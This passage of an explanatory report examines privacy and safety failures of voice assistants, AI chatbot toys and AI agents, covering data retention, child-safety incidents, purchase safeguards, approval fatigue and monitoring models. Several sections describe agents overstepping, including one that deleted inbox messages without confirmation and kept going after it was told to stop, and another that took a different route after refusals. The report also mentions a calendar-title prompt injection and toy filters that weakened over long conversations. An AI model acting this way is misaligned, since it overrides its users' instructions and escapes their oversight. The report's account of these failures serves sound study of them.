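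Most voice recordings were short, which limited what a reviewer could learn about any one person. But an agent's record of a single errand can cover half an hour of somebody's email, calendar and bank statements. So far, the public evidence of reviewers seeing intimate material concerns speakers, phones and glasses. No similar leak seems to have exposed the review of agents' screenshots. The evidence about voice assistants emerged only after workers talked to reporters, years after the products went on sale.

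The rules that companies have published for their assistants vary a good deal:

| Assistant | What the company keeps | What people may review | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, since at least 2019 | Recordings, including accidental ones, which customers can ask it to delete | A very small sample of requests | US District Court for the Western District of Washington |
| Siri, after August 2019 | Transcripts, and audio only from users who opt in | Audio from those users, with access limited to Apple employees | Apple |
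| Google Assistant, as of April 2026 | No audio by default | The text of requests, detached from the user's account; reviewers include outside companies | Google |
| Meta's AI glasses, early 2026 | Voice recordings for product improvement only with consent | Conversations with the AI, which software or people may check | The Decoder and Gioino |

Apple and Google responded to the 2019 reports mainly by keeping less audio. This protects people when the sensitive part of a recording is a voice or a background noise. It would protect users of an agent much less, because a medical letter is just as private in text. Letting reviewers read the text of a request reveals fairly little when the request is "set a timer for ten minutes", but if the same rule applied to an agent that summarises email, reviewers could read the email too.

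Some of that email comes from people who have never used the agent. They are in a similar position to Tesoriero, who lived with an Echo but had never accepted Amazon's terms. The law may help them less, because US federal wiretap law generally allows an interception if one party to the communication has agreed to it, and the owner of the inbox is a party to every message in it. Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer who spoke to Gioino about Meta's glasses, argues that privacy laws protect the wearers and do little for the people they film. An agent's user can similarly share a friend's secrets without either of them thinking about it.

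Running the agent at home solves only part of the problem. OpenClaw's notes stay on the owner's disk, so its developers have no central archive for contractors to read. But if the owner uses a hosted language model, the conversation and the notes still go to the model's provider, and the provider's rules for keeping and reviewing data apply.

Software is taking over some of the reviewing. Meta's terms for its AI allow review to be "automated or manual", and The Decoder describes how Meta trained SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in images, by having other models propose outlines that people and software then corrected. Fewer people therefore need to look at routine material. But if the software sends people whatever it can't handle, as Google's did with voice commands, the remaining reviewers may see a higher share of strange or intimate material. Automated review also requires the company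 to hold the data, so a thief could steal it or a court could order the company to hand it over.

Agents' makers also need some of this data for disputes over purchases, and the draft AI AGENT Act would require them to keep records. Those records don't have to include screen recordings. In the case of the shirt that a customer told an agent not to buy, the instruction, the order and the time of each would settle most of the dispute. A provider could keep those for as long as a customer can dispute the charge, and delete the screenshots within days unless the customer reports a problem.

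## What went wrong when children and others shared the assistant?

A smart speaker responds to anyone in the room, but it normally runs on one adult's account, with that adult's payment card, contacts and history. Older assistants could not reliably identify who was speaking, so a six-year-old could order a dollhouse with her parents' money. Sharing a speaker also compromised other users' privacy, because the account holder could look up what they had said.

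### Children's recordings that Amazon kept

Amazon has offered Alexa products for children under 13 since May 2018. By 2023, more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to the FTC. A profile contained the child's name, birth date and gender, and Amazon used an identifier to link it to the child's recordings and their transcripts.

The 1998 Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives parents control over the information companies collect online from children under 13. In May 2023 the US government accused Amazon of breaking the FTC's rule under this law. The complaint alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default, although the rule lets companies keep such data only as long as they need it. It also alleged that when parents asked for deletion, Amazon removed the files from some databases but kept transcripts elsewhere, still linked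 to the child's account and available for developing products.

Adults had similar problems with their data. Amazon discovered in early 2018 that it was not fully deleting customers' location data, and the FTC says the company did not get the problem under control until early 2022. For at least a year, 30,000 employees could also open customers' voice recordings, and many of them had no business reason to.

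Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty, about $31 per child profile, which went to the government and not to the families. The court order also requires Amazon to delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. Once a customer has asked Amazon to delete voice, location or children's data, Amazon may not use it "for the creation or improvement of any data product", as quoted by the privacy group EPIC in *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* (2023). This limit does not cover recordings that no parent has asked Amazon to delete.

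Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching Alexa for children and required a parent's verified consent. It also said it kept recordings until parents deleted them, both to let parents see how their children used Alexa and to improve its services. Some parents probably did want to check the recordings, but that can't explain why Amazon would keep a transcript after a parent had asked it to delete the recording. The two sides settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

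The FTC amended its children's privacy rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now explicitly bars companies from keeping children's personal information indefinitely, and requires a parent's separate consent before they share it with most other companies. It also treats a voiceprint, the measurements that software uses to recognise a person's voice, as personal information.

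### A penny and a half-plugged charger

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge. Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* quotes the answer from a tweet by her mother, Kristin Livdahl. The answer began "Here's something I found on the web" and named the site ourcommunitynow.com. Alexa told the girl to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, which can cause an electric shock or a fire.

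Boing Boing's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to electrocute herself* (2021) reports that Amazon told the BBC it had acted quickly to fix the error and had updated Alexa so that it would not recommend such an activity again.

Alexa apparently found a passage that matched the word "challenge" and read it out. The advice would have been dangerous for an adult too, so recognising that a child had asked would have solved only part of the problem. The Whopper prank did little harm because the speakers only read the text aloud, but a child can follow spoken instructions.

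### Testing the skills made for children

Amazon applied stricter rules to skills in its Kids category than to others. *SkillBot* (Le, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested how well the rules worked, using a program that typed requests to Alexa through Amazon's developer tools, read the answers and tried different replies. The program collected 31,966 conversations from 3,434 children's skills.

Commercial filters flagged the language in 33 of these skills. Four researchers reviewed each one, and at least three of the four judged eight skills unsuitable for children. One of the eight offered a fact about pigs' orgasms, and another specialised in insults. A further 20 skills asked for personal information, which was a name in 15 cases, an age in three and a birthday in two. None of the 20 had requested any permission from the user.

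The 28 risky skills made up less than 1% of the total, but the true number may be higher. The researchers checked samples of 100 unflagged skills by hand and found no problems, but a sample of that size could still miss a problem that affects 2% of skills, or nearly 70 more. Some of the bad content was also hard to reach. In one of the eight unsuitable skills, the program found the offending line only at the eleventh step of a conversation, and a reviewer with only a few minutes would probably not have got that far.

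The researchers then showed sample conversations to 232 American parents who owned an Echo. About 43% were uncomfortable with the rude conversations, but only 12% were uncomfortable with those that asked for personal information. Most parents also thought the rude skills could not have been designed for families, though all of these skills came from the Kids category. Children used the Echo in 92% of these homes. It was usually an ordinary model, which has the children's settings off by default.

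A child could also say the correct phrase and still open the wrong skill. The researchers found 581 phrases that a children's skill shared with a skill for general users, and Alexa prioritized the general skill for 27% of them. That skill might be harmless, but a child using a speaker without a screen would have had little way to tell that it wasn't the children's one.

### Partners, relatives and a stranger's recordings

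Adults also misused shared devices, and they were usually people the owner knew. In July 2022, university researchers surveyed 483 Americans about the previous five years. Among those who owned a smart speaker, 40% said someone had used it without explicit permission. Many of these uses were harmless, such as a friend putting on music. But across all home devices, at least 19% of respondents described a use that had upset them or made them uncomfortable.

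Some of these incidents were pranks or accidents, such as when one person's aunt asked a speaker about deals and set off a purchase. Others were frightening. One respondent's partner got the login for a video doorbell and used it to watch the respondent come home, leave and work in the garden. The respondent found out only when the partner spoke through the doorbell to scare them. The survey can't show how common such monitoring is among couples. Although this case involved a doorbell, an Echo gives a partner similar opportunities.

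Anyone who can sign in to an Alexa account can read and hear the requests everyone in the house has made. They can also change the lights or heating remotely if the speaker controls them. Amazon offers the history so that customers can check and delete their data, and it defended keeping children's recordings partly on the grounds that parents could review them. That makes sense for a parent of a five-year-old, but a controlling partner can use the same page to monitor another adult.

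In 2018 Amazon sent one customer's Alexa recordings to a stranger. A man in Germany had used his right under European data protection law to ask Amazon for everything it held about him. Two months later he received a 100-megabyte file that included about 1,700 Alexa recordings, although he owned no Echo, according to MIT Technology Review's *A man asked for his data from Amazon* (2018). The recordings came from another customer's living room, bedroom and shower. Volunteers in the study Mozilla described gave their Echos 18 commands a day, and at that rate 1,700 recordings would cover about three months.

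He told Amazon, which deleted the files from its server without answering him. He had saved copies, which he gave to the German computer magazine c't. The magazine's *Amazon Sends Alexa Voice Records to Random Customer* (2018) says one of its journalists quickly identified the victim from names and local weather forecasts in the recordings. Amazon had not told the victim about the leak. It called the case an isolated incident, but c't said nobody could tell whether that was true.

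A mistake inside Amazon caused this, not a shared speaker. The mistake was so damaging because Amazon kept recordings indefinitely, and those recordings could have exposed anyone who had spoken near that Echo.

### Can a speaker recognise who is talking?

An assistant that could identify each person by voice could in principle apply the right rules to each of them. To set this up, a user says a few phrases, and the software computes a voiceprint from them. It compares later requests with the stored voiceprints and, if one is close enough, applies that person's settings.

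As with wake words, no voice-matching threshold removes both kinds of error. If it is strict, a parent with a cold will sometimes get the children's version, and if it is loose, an older child may pass for a parent.

An undated Amazon guide for parents described a planned feature that would recognise a child's voice on any Echo in the home and immediately switch to suitable content. Until it arrived, parents had to set up the entire speaker as a child's device, which works better in a child's bedroom than in a shared kitchen.

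Companies also need recordings of children to make their assistants better at recognising when a child is speaking. The FTC noted that children's speech differs markedly from adults', which made Amazon's collection valuable for training. A company that promptly deletes children's recordings therefore has less training material. It could instead pay fully informed families for recordings, though that would cost more.

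### A story about a princess

By 2026 Alexa could apply a child's settings and still say something alarming. That February a Texas mother, Christine Hosterman, wrote on Facebook that Alexa had asked her four-year-old daughter what she was wearing. The Cincinnati television station WXIX investigated, and WBBJ carried its report as *Mom says Amazon Alexa device asked 4-year-old girl what she was wearing* (2026). The girl had asked for a silly story, then started telling her own about a princess. Alexa interrupted with "Hold that thought" and said it would love to see what she was wearing. When she said she had a skirt on, it asked to take a look.

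Amazon said Alexa had misunderstood a request and tried to start Show and Tell, an Alexa+ feature that describes what is in front of the camera. Because the device was using a child profile, a safeguard blocked the feature and the camera never turned on. A technology expert interviewed by WXIX suspected instead that a person had taken over the conversation, which Amazon called "functionally impossible".

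The screenshots fit Amazon's explanation better. A feature that describes camera images would naturally begin by offering to take a look, and The Daily Dot's *I flipped out* reports that Alexa then said the feature "isn't quite ready for kids". Hosterman noticed that the transcript later contained an extra line about the girl's pants. Amazon said its employees cannot edit transcripts, but that on-screen text may update as a conversation is finalised. Only Amazon has the logs that could show what happened.

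If Amazon is right, the child profile worked as intended by keeping the camera off. But the safeguard didn't cover the conversation leading up to that point, so Alexa could still ask a small child to show it her clothes. Hosterman made a similar objection, that Alexa was already treating her daughter as a child when it asked. Amazon has since changed the software so that, on a child profile, Alexa replies that the feature is unavailable.

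A second story is less well supported, because it rests only on a mother's word. *Woman Says Her Kid Was Asking Alexa Questions About Pokemon* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a TikTok video in which the mother says Alexa asked her son, who was nearly five, for his name and age and whether he had brothers or sisters. Her account is plausible, because an assistant built for conversation will ask friendly questions back. These questions would be small talk from an adult visitor, but a device that records the answers is requesting the same kind of details that the 20 children's skills had asked for.

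### Chatbots inside soft toys

Tests of toys with built-in chatbots suggest that toy makers don't find this any easier than Amazon does, even though they know from the start that children will use the product. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, first tested such toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025). The worst result came from Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that could talk at length about sex and tell users where to find knives and matches. Its maker, FoloToy, temporarily suspended sales.

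Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports the results of PIRG's 2026 tests of seven toys. Kumma had improved and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. The GoLabs AI Panda did so too, and gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives at home. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as the conversation went on.

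Two other toys listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. One of them, a robotic pet from Ropet, also unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in a mode the company says prevents this.

Other testers found similar problems. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that a January 2026 assessment by the advocacy group Common Sense Media judged more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children. NBC News got a plush cat to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). Testers try to provoke such responses, so a child having an ordinary conversation with the toy will hear far less of this. But children do ask where things are kept, and a toy that tells them can endanger them even when no one is trying to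 trick it.

*AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in a BBC test, a toy for three-year-olds answered a question about sex with a message meant for someone at risk of self-harm, and that nobody could find out who made the toy. After the penny challenge, Livdahl could complain to Amazon and Amazon could change Alexa, but the owner of this toy has no known maker to complain to.

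*Sex, drugs, and knives* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the toy company Bondu left about 50,000 private chats between children and its plush toy on a website that anyone with a Gmail account could open. The 2018 leak in Germany was much smaller, sending one customer's recordings to one man.

### Whose age does a company check?

R.J. Cross, PIRG's lead researcher on the toys, blames much of the problem on models designed for adults. Some AI companies say their chatbots are not for children but let toy makers use them and rely on the toy makers to add safeguards. A letter from more than 155 child safety groups and experts described a plush bunny for ages three and up that could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13. Many of the toys on Amazon's US site were advertised for three-year-olds, while their listings' age settings read 16 to 18.

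Stricter age checks at sign-up would not help much here, because a toy maker or a parent signs up and the child starts talking later. Amazon's requirement of verified parental consent has the same limit, since it establishes that an adult approved the service but not who is speaking. A company could estimate age from the conversation, but it would have to analyse what children say to protect them, and it would sometimes be wrong.

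Lawmakers and shops have started to restrict AI chatbot toys. On 24 November 2026 New York's governor signed a five-year ban on selling them, which takes effect on 22 February 2027, after the Christmas season. California will ban their sale for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. By early December Amazon was removing most of these toys from its shop. Brands now need Amazon's approval before selling them there. Arntz reports that they must show they offer content filters, parental controls and a way for parents to delete their child's data.

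Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a child advocacy group, welcomed the change but said that a few toys had slipped through and that it was unclear how Amazon would vet new ones (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). The vetting method matters because the filters in the failing toys weakened over long conversations. A brief check before approval would miss that weakening, just as it could have missed the line eleven steps into a children's skill.

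### A private phone and a shared calendar

A personal agent on one adult's locked phone avoids many of these failures. Parents do hand their phones to children, but they usually know when they do.

The agent still has to work with things that several people share, such as a calendar. In the Gemini demonstration, an attacker put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. A family member could do the same by accident. If a man adds "cancel dentist?" to a shared calendar as a reminder to himself, his wife's agent, which she has asked to keep the week in order, might cancel the appointment.

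An agent in a group chat can identify who is asking much more reliably than a voice assistant can, because the messaging app attaches the sender's account to each message. But the agent also needs rules about what each person is allowed to request. If a 14-year-old writes "order the usual" in the family chat, the agent may identify the sender correctly but have no rule about whether they can spend a parent's money. Everyone in the chat also sees the reply, which could expose information from the owner's private email if the agent uses it to answer a question about Friday evening.

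Shared assistants can reveal one person's information to another, and this problem carries over most directly to agents on family accounts. In the survey of American households, one person said that a visitor accidentally mentioned an Amazon cart and the device then read out everything the owner had put in it the day before. An agent stores much more than the contents of a cart, so if both parents use the same account, an agent that has helped one of them plan a surprise party could reveal it to the other.

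A controlling partner with the password could learn far more from an agent's history than from an Echo's. The history might show a request to find a divorce lawyer, the emails that followed and the time of the appointment. Public reports of such cases are hard to find so far, but that is weak reassurance because the person with the doorbell found out only when the partner chose to reveal it.

Separate accounts can do more here than better voice recognition. Redeker (2026), in *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*, recalls that an advertisement in a marble game offered her daughter, then about seven, an AI friend. When the girl tapped to download it, her child account sent a request to her mother's phone, and her mother refused. The account established who was asking and who had to agree, although it did not block the advertisement. A family's agent would need the same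 information every time it read the shared calendar, answered in the group chat or placed an order.

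## Did confirmations, PINs and mute buttons protect people?

The download request that Redeker refused went to her own phone, where her daughter could not answer it. Smart speakers mostly put their questions to the whole room, and several of their other safeguards did nothing until an owner found them in an app. Alexa offered the following:

| Safeguard | Failure it was meant to prevent | On by default? | How it could fail |
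|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken confirmation of an order | Misheard or accidental orders | Yes | Anyone in the room can say "yes" |
| Four-digit purchase code | Orders by children and visitors | No | Other people hear the owner say it |
| Orders from recognised voices only | Orders by children and visitors | No | It leaves out digital purchases |
| Mute button | Accidental recording | No, the owner has to press it | Owners forget it, or want the speaker to keep listening |
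| Indicator light | Recording that nobody notices | Yes | Nobody is looking |
| Review and deletion page | Recordings kept for years | The page exists, but the owner has to choose deletion | Owners don't know about it, and it works only afterwards |

### A code the whole room can hear

The purchase code was the main defence against another unwanted order like the dollhouse. Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* lists seven steps for setting a four-digit code, which the owner then has to say aloud when ordering. Mashable's *How parents can avoid this nightmare scenario* (2017) called the code more or less worthless once a child has heard it. The app also displayed the code in plain text, according to How-To Geek's *How to enable, disable and PIN protect voice purchasing*.

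Ponticello, Fassl and Krombholz (2021), in *Exploring Authentication for Security-Sensitive Tasks on Smart Home Voice Assistants*, interviewed 16 Alexa users in central Europe about paying bills and unlocking doors by voice. The users worried most that somebody would overhear the code. One predicted that people would reuse their debit card PIN, which an eavesdropper would then learn. Some thought the code would help prevent accidental commands, since they could not imagine saying it in casual conversation. So the code works best against televisions and misheard talk, which the spoken "yes" already stopped most of the time, and worst against a child who lives in the house.

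The interviewees would have preferred voice recognition, if they could trust it. Alexa can limit orders to voices it recognizes, but according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, this doesn't cover Kindle books, Prime videos or other digital purchases. Amazon refunds accidental digital purchases if the customer asks within seven days. Recognition also depends on stored recordings. If an owner tells Amazon not to save any, Amazon deletes the account's voice IDs, so a family can't both limit orders by voice and stop Amazon from saving recordings.

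In 2017 Google Home had voice ordering off by default. Once an owner turned it on, each order could contain only one item, from a listed shop, for at most $100. The $100 limit would have blocked the order for the Dallas dollhouse, which cost at least $150, no matter who asked for it or who said "yes". Mashable still thought Google's restrictions were little consolation to parents.

### Who pressed the mute button?

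For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub asked 17 smart-speaker owners to keep a diary for a week and then interviewed them at home. Eleven knew about the mute button, but only two used it, one of them mainly to stop a child playing with the speaker. Four said that pressing a button defeated the purpose of a hands-free device. Two discovered the button during the interview and assumed it silenced the loudspeaker. Others did not trust it, and nine said they would first think of unplugging the speaker.

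Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 owners for *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019) and found that 18.6% had ever done anything to protect their privacy from the device. About 8% had switched off the microphone or unplugged the speaker. *What's up with Privacy?* (2017) reports that a much larger share, 47% of respondents, said they muted the microphone, and that nearly a quarter did not know they could.

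The wording probably explains part of the gap. Malkin and colleagues asked an open question about privacy, which would miss people who mute for other reasons or who had forgotten doing it. Muting was also common in the Saudi homes that *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025) describes, although many interviewees had never found the companies' other privacy settings. A sizeable minority of owners probably mute their speakers sometimes, but these surveys don't measure how often they remember to do so before a private conversation.

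The indicator light needed no setup, but an accidental recording was usually over before anyone looked at the light. One of Malkin and colleagues' respondents had instead turned on an optional beep, which can be heard from across the room.

### Nine people who deleted something

Few owners deleted recordings from the review page. Of the 116 owners Malkin and colleagues studied, 51 knew the page existed, 28 knew they could delete recordings there, and about nine had done so. Carnegie Mellon's *Smart speakers & privacy choices* cites another 2019 study in which 11% had deleted their device's history.

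Most of the 116 said they had never had a privacy concern about their speaker. But when the survey played them up to five of their own recordings, chosen at random, 45% wanted to delete at least one. That is roughly 52 people, compared with the nine who had deleted anything before. Several objected to finding a child's voice among the recordings. More than a tenth of the recordings were unintentional, far above the 1% that the judge in the Alexa lawsuit mentioned, though here the owners decided which ones counted.

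Amazon now offers to delete voice recordings automatically after three or 18 months, a feature most of those surveyed said they would use, but the owner has to turn it on. Even after deletion, Amazon may keep records of what Alexa did in response to a request, and any systems it has already trained on the recordings.

Amazon has removed the strongest of these controls. Until 28 March 2025, some Echo owners could select "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the device process their commands itself without sending audio to Amazon. UNB's *Amazon to end little-used echo privacy feature that prevented voice recording transfers* reports that the option was available on three Echo models to US users with English settings, and that fewer than 0.03% of customers used it. If that percentage is of all Echo customers, most of them could not have used the option.

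Amazon's reason was that Alexa's new generative AI features need the computing power of its cloud, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. It moved the affected owners to a setting called "Don't save recordings", which sends their audio to Amazon. Amazon deletes the audio after processing but keeps a transcript for 30 days.

### Thirty approvals a day

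A voice order needed one confirmation. An agent that books a trip might ask before it opens the calendar, logs in to an airline, pays, emails the hotel and shares the itinerary, so a busy user could face dozens of requests a day. Suppose that an agent asks for 30 approvals a day, that one request in 500 is harmful, and that the user refuses only a tenth of the harmful ones:

`30 × 365 / 500 ≈ 22 harmful requests a year`

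`22 × 0.9 ≈ 20 that the user approves`

This user's habit of approving every request is understandable, because approval is the right answer 499 times out of 500. If a careful check took ten seconds, checking every request would take about 30 hours a year.

The refusal rate of a tenth is close to the result of the best available experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professionals using Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the participants, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

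These people knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They were working in a test environment, not on their own files, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic had a reason to publish a low number, because it was promoting a replacement for manual approval. Even if real users rejected three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve most of them.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This high rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading the requests, because a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.8%. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about system commands.

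Experience seems to have the same effect. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study from February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some of them had presumably replaced approvals with another kind of supervision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit or fatigue. This warning applies to any agent that uses past approvals to decide when it can stop asking.

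### Requests that leave out the danger

Paying attention to an approval request helps only if the request contains what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the request had too little information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves everything in the script.

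A harmless-looking step can also complete something harmful. An agent might save a payslip in a folder and, an hour later, ask to share that folder with a colleague. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge such an action may lie outside the action itself. Alexa's question about a single order rarely had this problem, because the user only needed to know the product and the price.

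Clearer wording and fewer permission requests seem to help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The software described each of the agent's 18 actions in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading private messages.

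| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The participant, for all 18 actions | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the participant for anything it flagged | 53.9% |
| The participant's own standing rules, set in advance | about 40% |

In the second group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46% of them. In the third group, participants could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

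Yan recruited some of the third group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Not everything that people approved was a mistake, since a traveller may be glad of insurance they didn't ask for. Still, people blocked far more in Yan's study than in Anthropic's test, although the actions were milder. Manual approval will probably not get much better conditions than an 18-request session with readable descriptions.

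### Software that checks the agent

Anthropic replaced constant approvals with auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's riskier actions. The reviewing model lets safe actions run and blocks dangerous ones, and the agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Auto mode became the default for individual and team customers in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps.

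Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. At that rate, two or three of the 22 harmful requests a year would get through, compared with 20 for the inattentive user. But the commands in the experiment were blatant, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

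Other providers, including OpenAI, have their agents ask for confirmation only before serious steps. This relies on the model to ask, and Operator's egg order showed that it may not. Yan recalls a worse case. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox without confirmation and continued after she told it to stop.

### Ask the person or limit the agent?

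The case for having a person approve every consequential act is that only the user knows what they want. A spending limit of $100 would allow an unwanted $31 grocery order and block a flight that the user needs. People can also be good reviewers when they are asked about something worth reviewing. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. A plan shows the whole task, while a single command may mean little to the person reading it.

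Limits on what an agent can reach don't depend on the user staying alert. In Yan's study, "never" rules stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions they applied to. But participants chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules, probably because a ban on spending would also have blocked the airport ride they wanted. Anthropic describes isolating an agent from the rest of the computer as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability. An agent can also do damage within its limits. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed in the permitted workspace and still did more than the task required. One participant refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

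The evidence favours setting limits first, especially on losses that nobody can reverse, and asking the user only about what remains. Suppose limits and automatic checks cut the 30 daily requests to three, which still included every harmful one. If the user then refused 60% of the harmful ones, as Yan's participants did when they decided everything themselves, nine harmful actions a year would get through instead of 20. Nine is still too many if each could empty a bank account, so limits matter even when the questions work well.

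A spending limit also has to be enforced outside the model, because an attacker may manipulate the model into lifting it. A prepaid card with $100 on it can't pay out $200, whatever the model outputs. Google Home had much the same protection in 2017.

Messages are harder to limit this way, because an agent that can send a useful email can also send a damaging one. It is probably worth interrupting the user to ask for confirmation just before the agent sends a message. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding because he doesn't want to "click approve all the time". When the agent reviews other people's code on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out.

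## Which agent failures did voice assistants never have?

Amazon and Google replaced the software for speakers that people already owned, creating something close to a natural experiment. A language model took over from a fixed list of intents, while the rooms, lamps and microphones stayed the same. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, when a household switches, everyone in the home and every compatible device moves to Gemini at once. If a lamp worked with the old assistant on Monday but doesn't work with the new one on Tuesday, the new software is probably the cause.

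### The same speakers, rebuilt

Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, had a routine that made coffee on command. After the upgrade to Alexa+, it kept failing, and the assistant gave a different explanation almost every time (*How AI broke the smart home in 2025*, reposted by Digitpatrox, 2025). The old assistants nearly always turned on the lights for people who used the exact device names, but Tuohy found the new ones inconsistent with lights, timers, music and routines. The new assistants were better at harder requests, such as "I want it dimmer in here and warmer", which adjusted both the lamps and the thermostat.

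Other testers had similar trouble. Kevin Roose of The New York Times, quoted by 9to5Mac, found an early version "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks". In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), Martin Thalberg reports that he asked for a particular lamp to be set to a particular brightness, and Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating. He went back to the original Alexa after a week. His home is one of the few where someone has switched from the old software to the new and back, but he published only impressions, no counts.

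Google's customers complained mostly about delays. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that one owner's living room lights used to come on in under five seconds, but with Gemini the speaker acknowledged the command and then did nothing for 20 to 40 seconds. In the first weeks of early access, Google had warned on a help page that Gemini might not control devices properly and might set alarms for the wrong time, according to The Verge's *Google says its confusing Gemini Home rollout is going just great*.

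The technology reviewer David Pogue was the only tester to publish a score, in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*. He gave Alexa+ 135 tasks in the summer of 2026, and it got about half right. It handled his calendar flawlessly and ordered an Uber. But it told him to find his command history through buttons that did not exist, and it credited Ryan Gosling with four films and series he had never been in. Amazon told Pogue that most customers have a better experience, and that it had started fixing several of the bugs.

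Pogue took many of his tasks from Amazon's list of things to try, which includes writing songs and producing podcasts, so his score is not an error rate for everyday use. The original Alexa would have failed most of those tasks too, but there is no matching score for it.

Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) reached nearly the opposite verdict. Its reviewer, Daniel Wroclawski, could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering the lamp's name. When he remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ switched on the fan. Alexa+ also got both addresses wrong when he ordered an Uber, and for weeks it did not recognise his motorised kitchen curtain. But the original Alexa had become so unreliable that he had already started moving his home away from it. SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* likewise says Google Home was messy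 before Gemini arrived.

Some comparisons therefore make the old products look more reliable than they were. Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, described the older technology to Tuohy as 100 percent accurate. That may be fair for the step from a recognised sentence to an action, but the whole product was less accurate, since early owners' command logs contain many failed requests.

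### Did later versions improve?

The assistants have probably improved, but no published test can show by how much, because nobody seems to have given successive versions the same commands. Wroclawski's curtain started working without explanation. Reviewers disagreed about the software on Google's June 2026 speaker. HotHardware's *Google Home Speaker (2026) Review* called the speaker a great hub for Gemini, while Pickr's *Google Home Speaker reviewed* found the assistant "infuriatingly obtuse". Thalberg had his bad week in November 2026, but he was using an early-access version in Germany.

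Cohen (2026) argues in *One Year In, Your AI Voice Assistant Still Can't Do Its Job* that two independent reviews confirm the same failure at Amazon and Google. The first, the Consumer Reports review, criticised Amazon's phone app much more than its voice control. In the second, an August podcast, reviewers including Tuohy said Gemini for Home felt slower than Google Assistant and often could not control devices. A few prolific reviewers supply much of the evidence here.

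### Why a model can miss the light switch

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Tuohy that the old assistants were "template matchers". They looked for a keyword followed by certain words. A language model has to write the command itself, in the exact form that the lamp's or fan's programming interface accepts, and it can get any part of that command wrong.

A bathroom fan shows the difference. M.G. Siegler quotes a reviewer, probably Tuohy again, who used to say "Turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes" and get exactly that. In the old design, the request amounts to one function with two slots:

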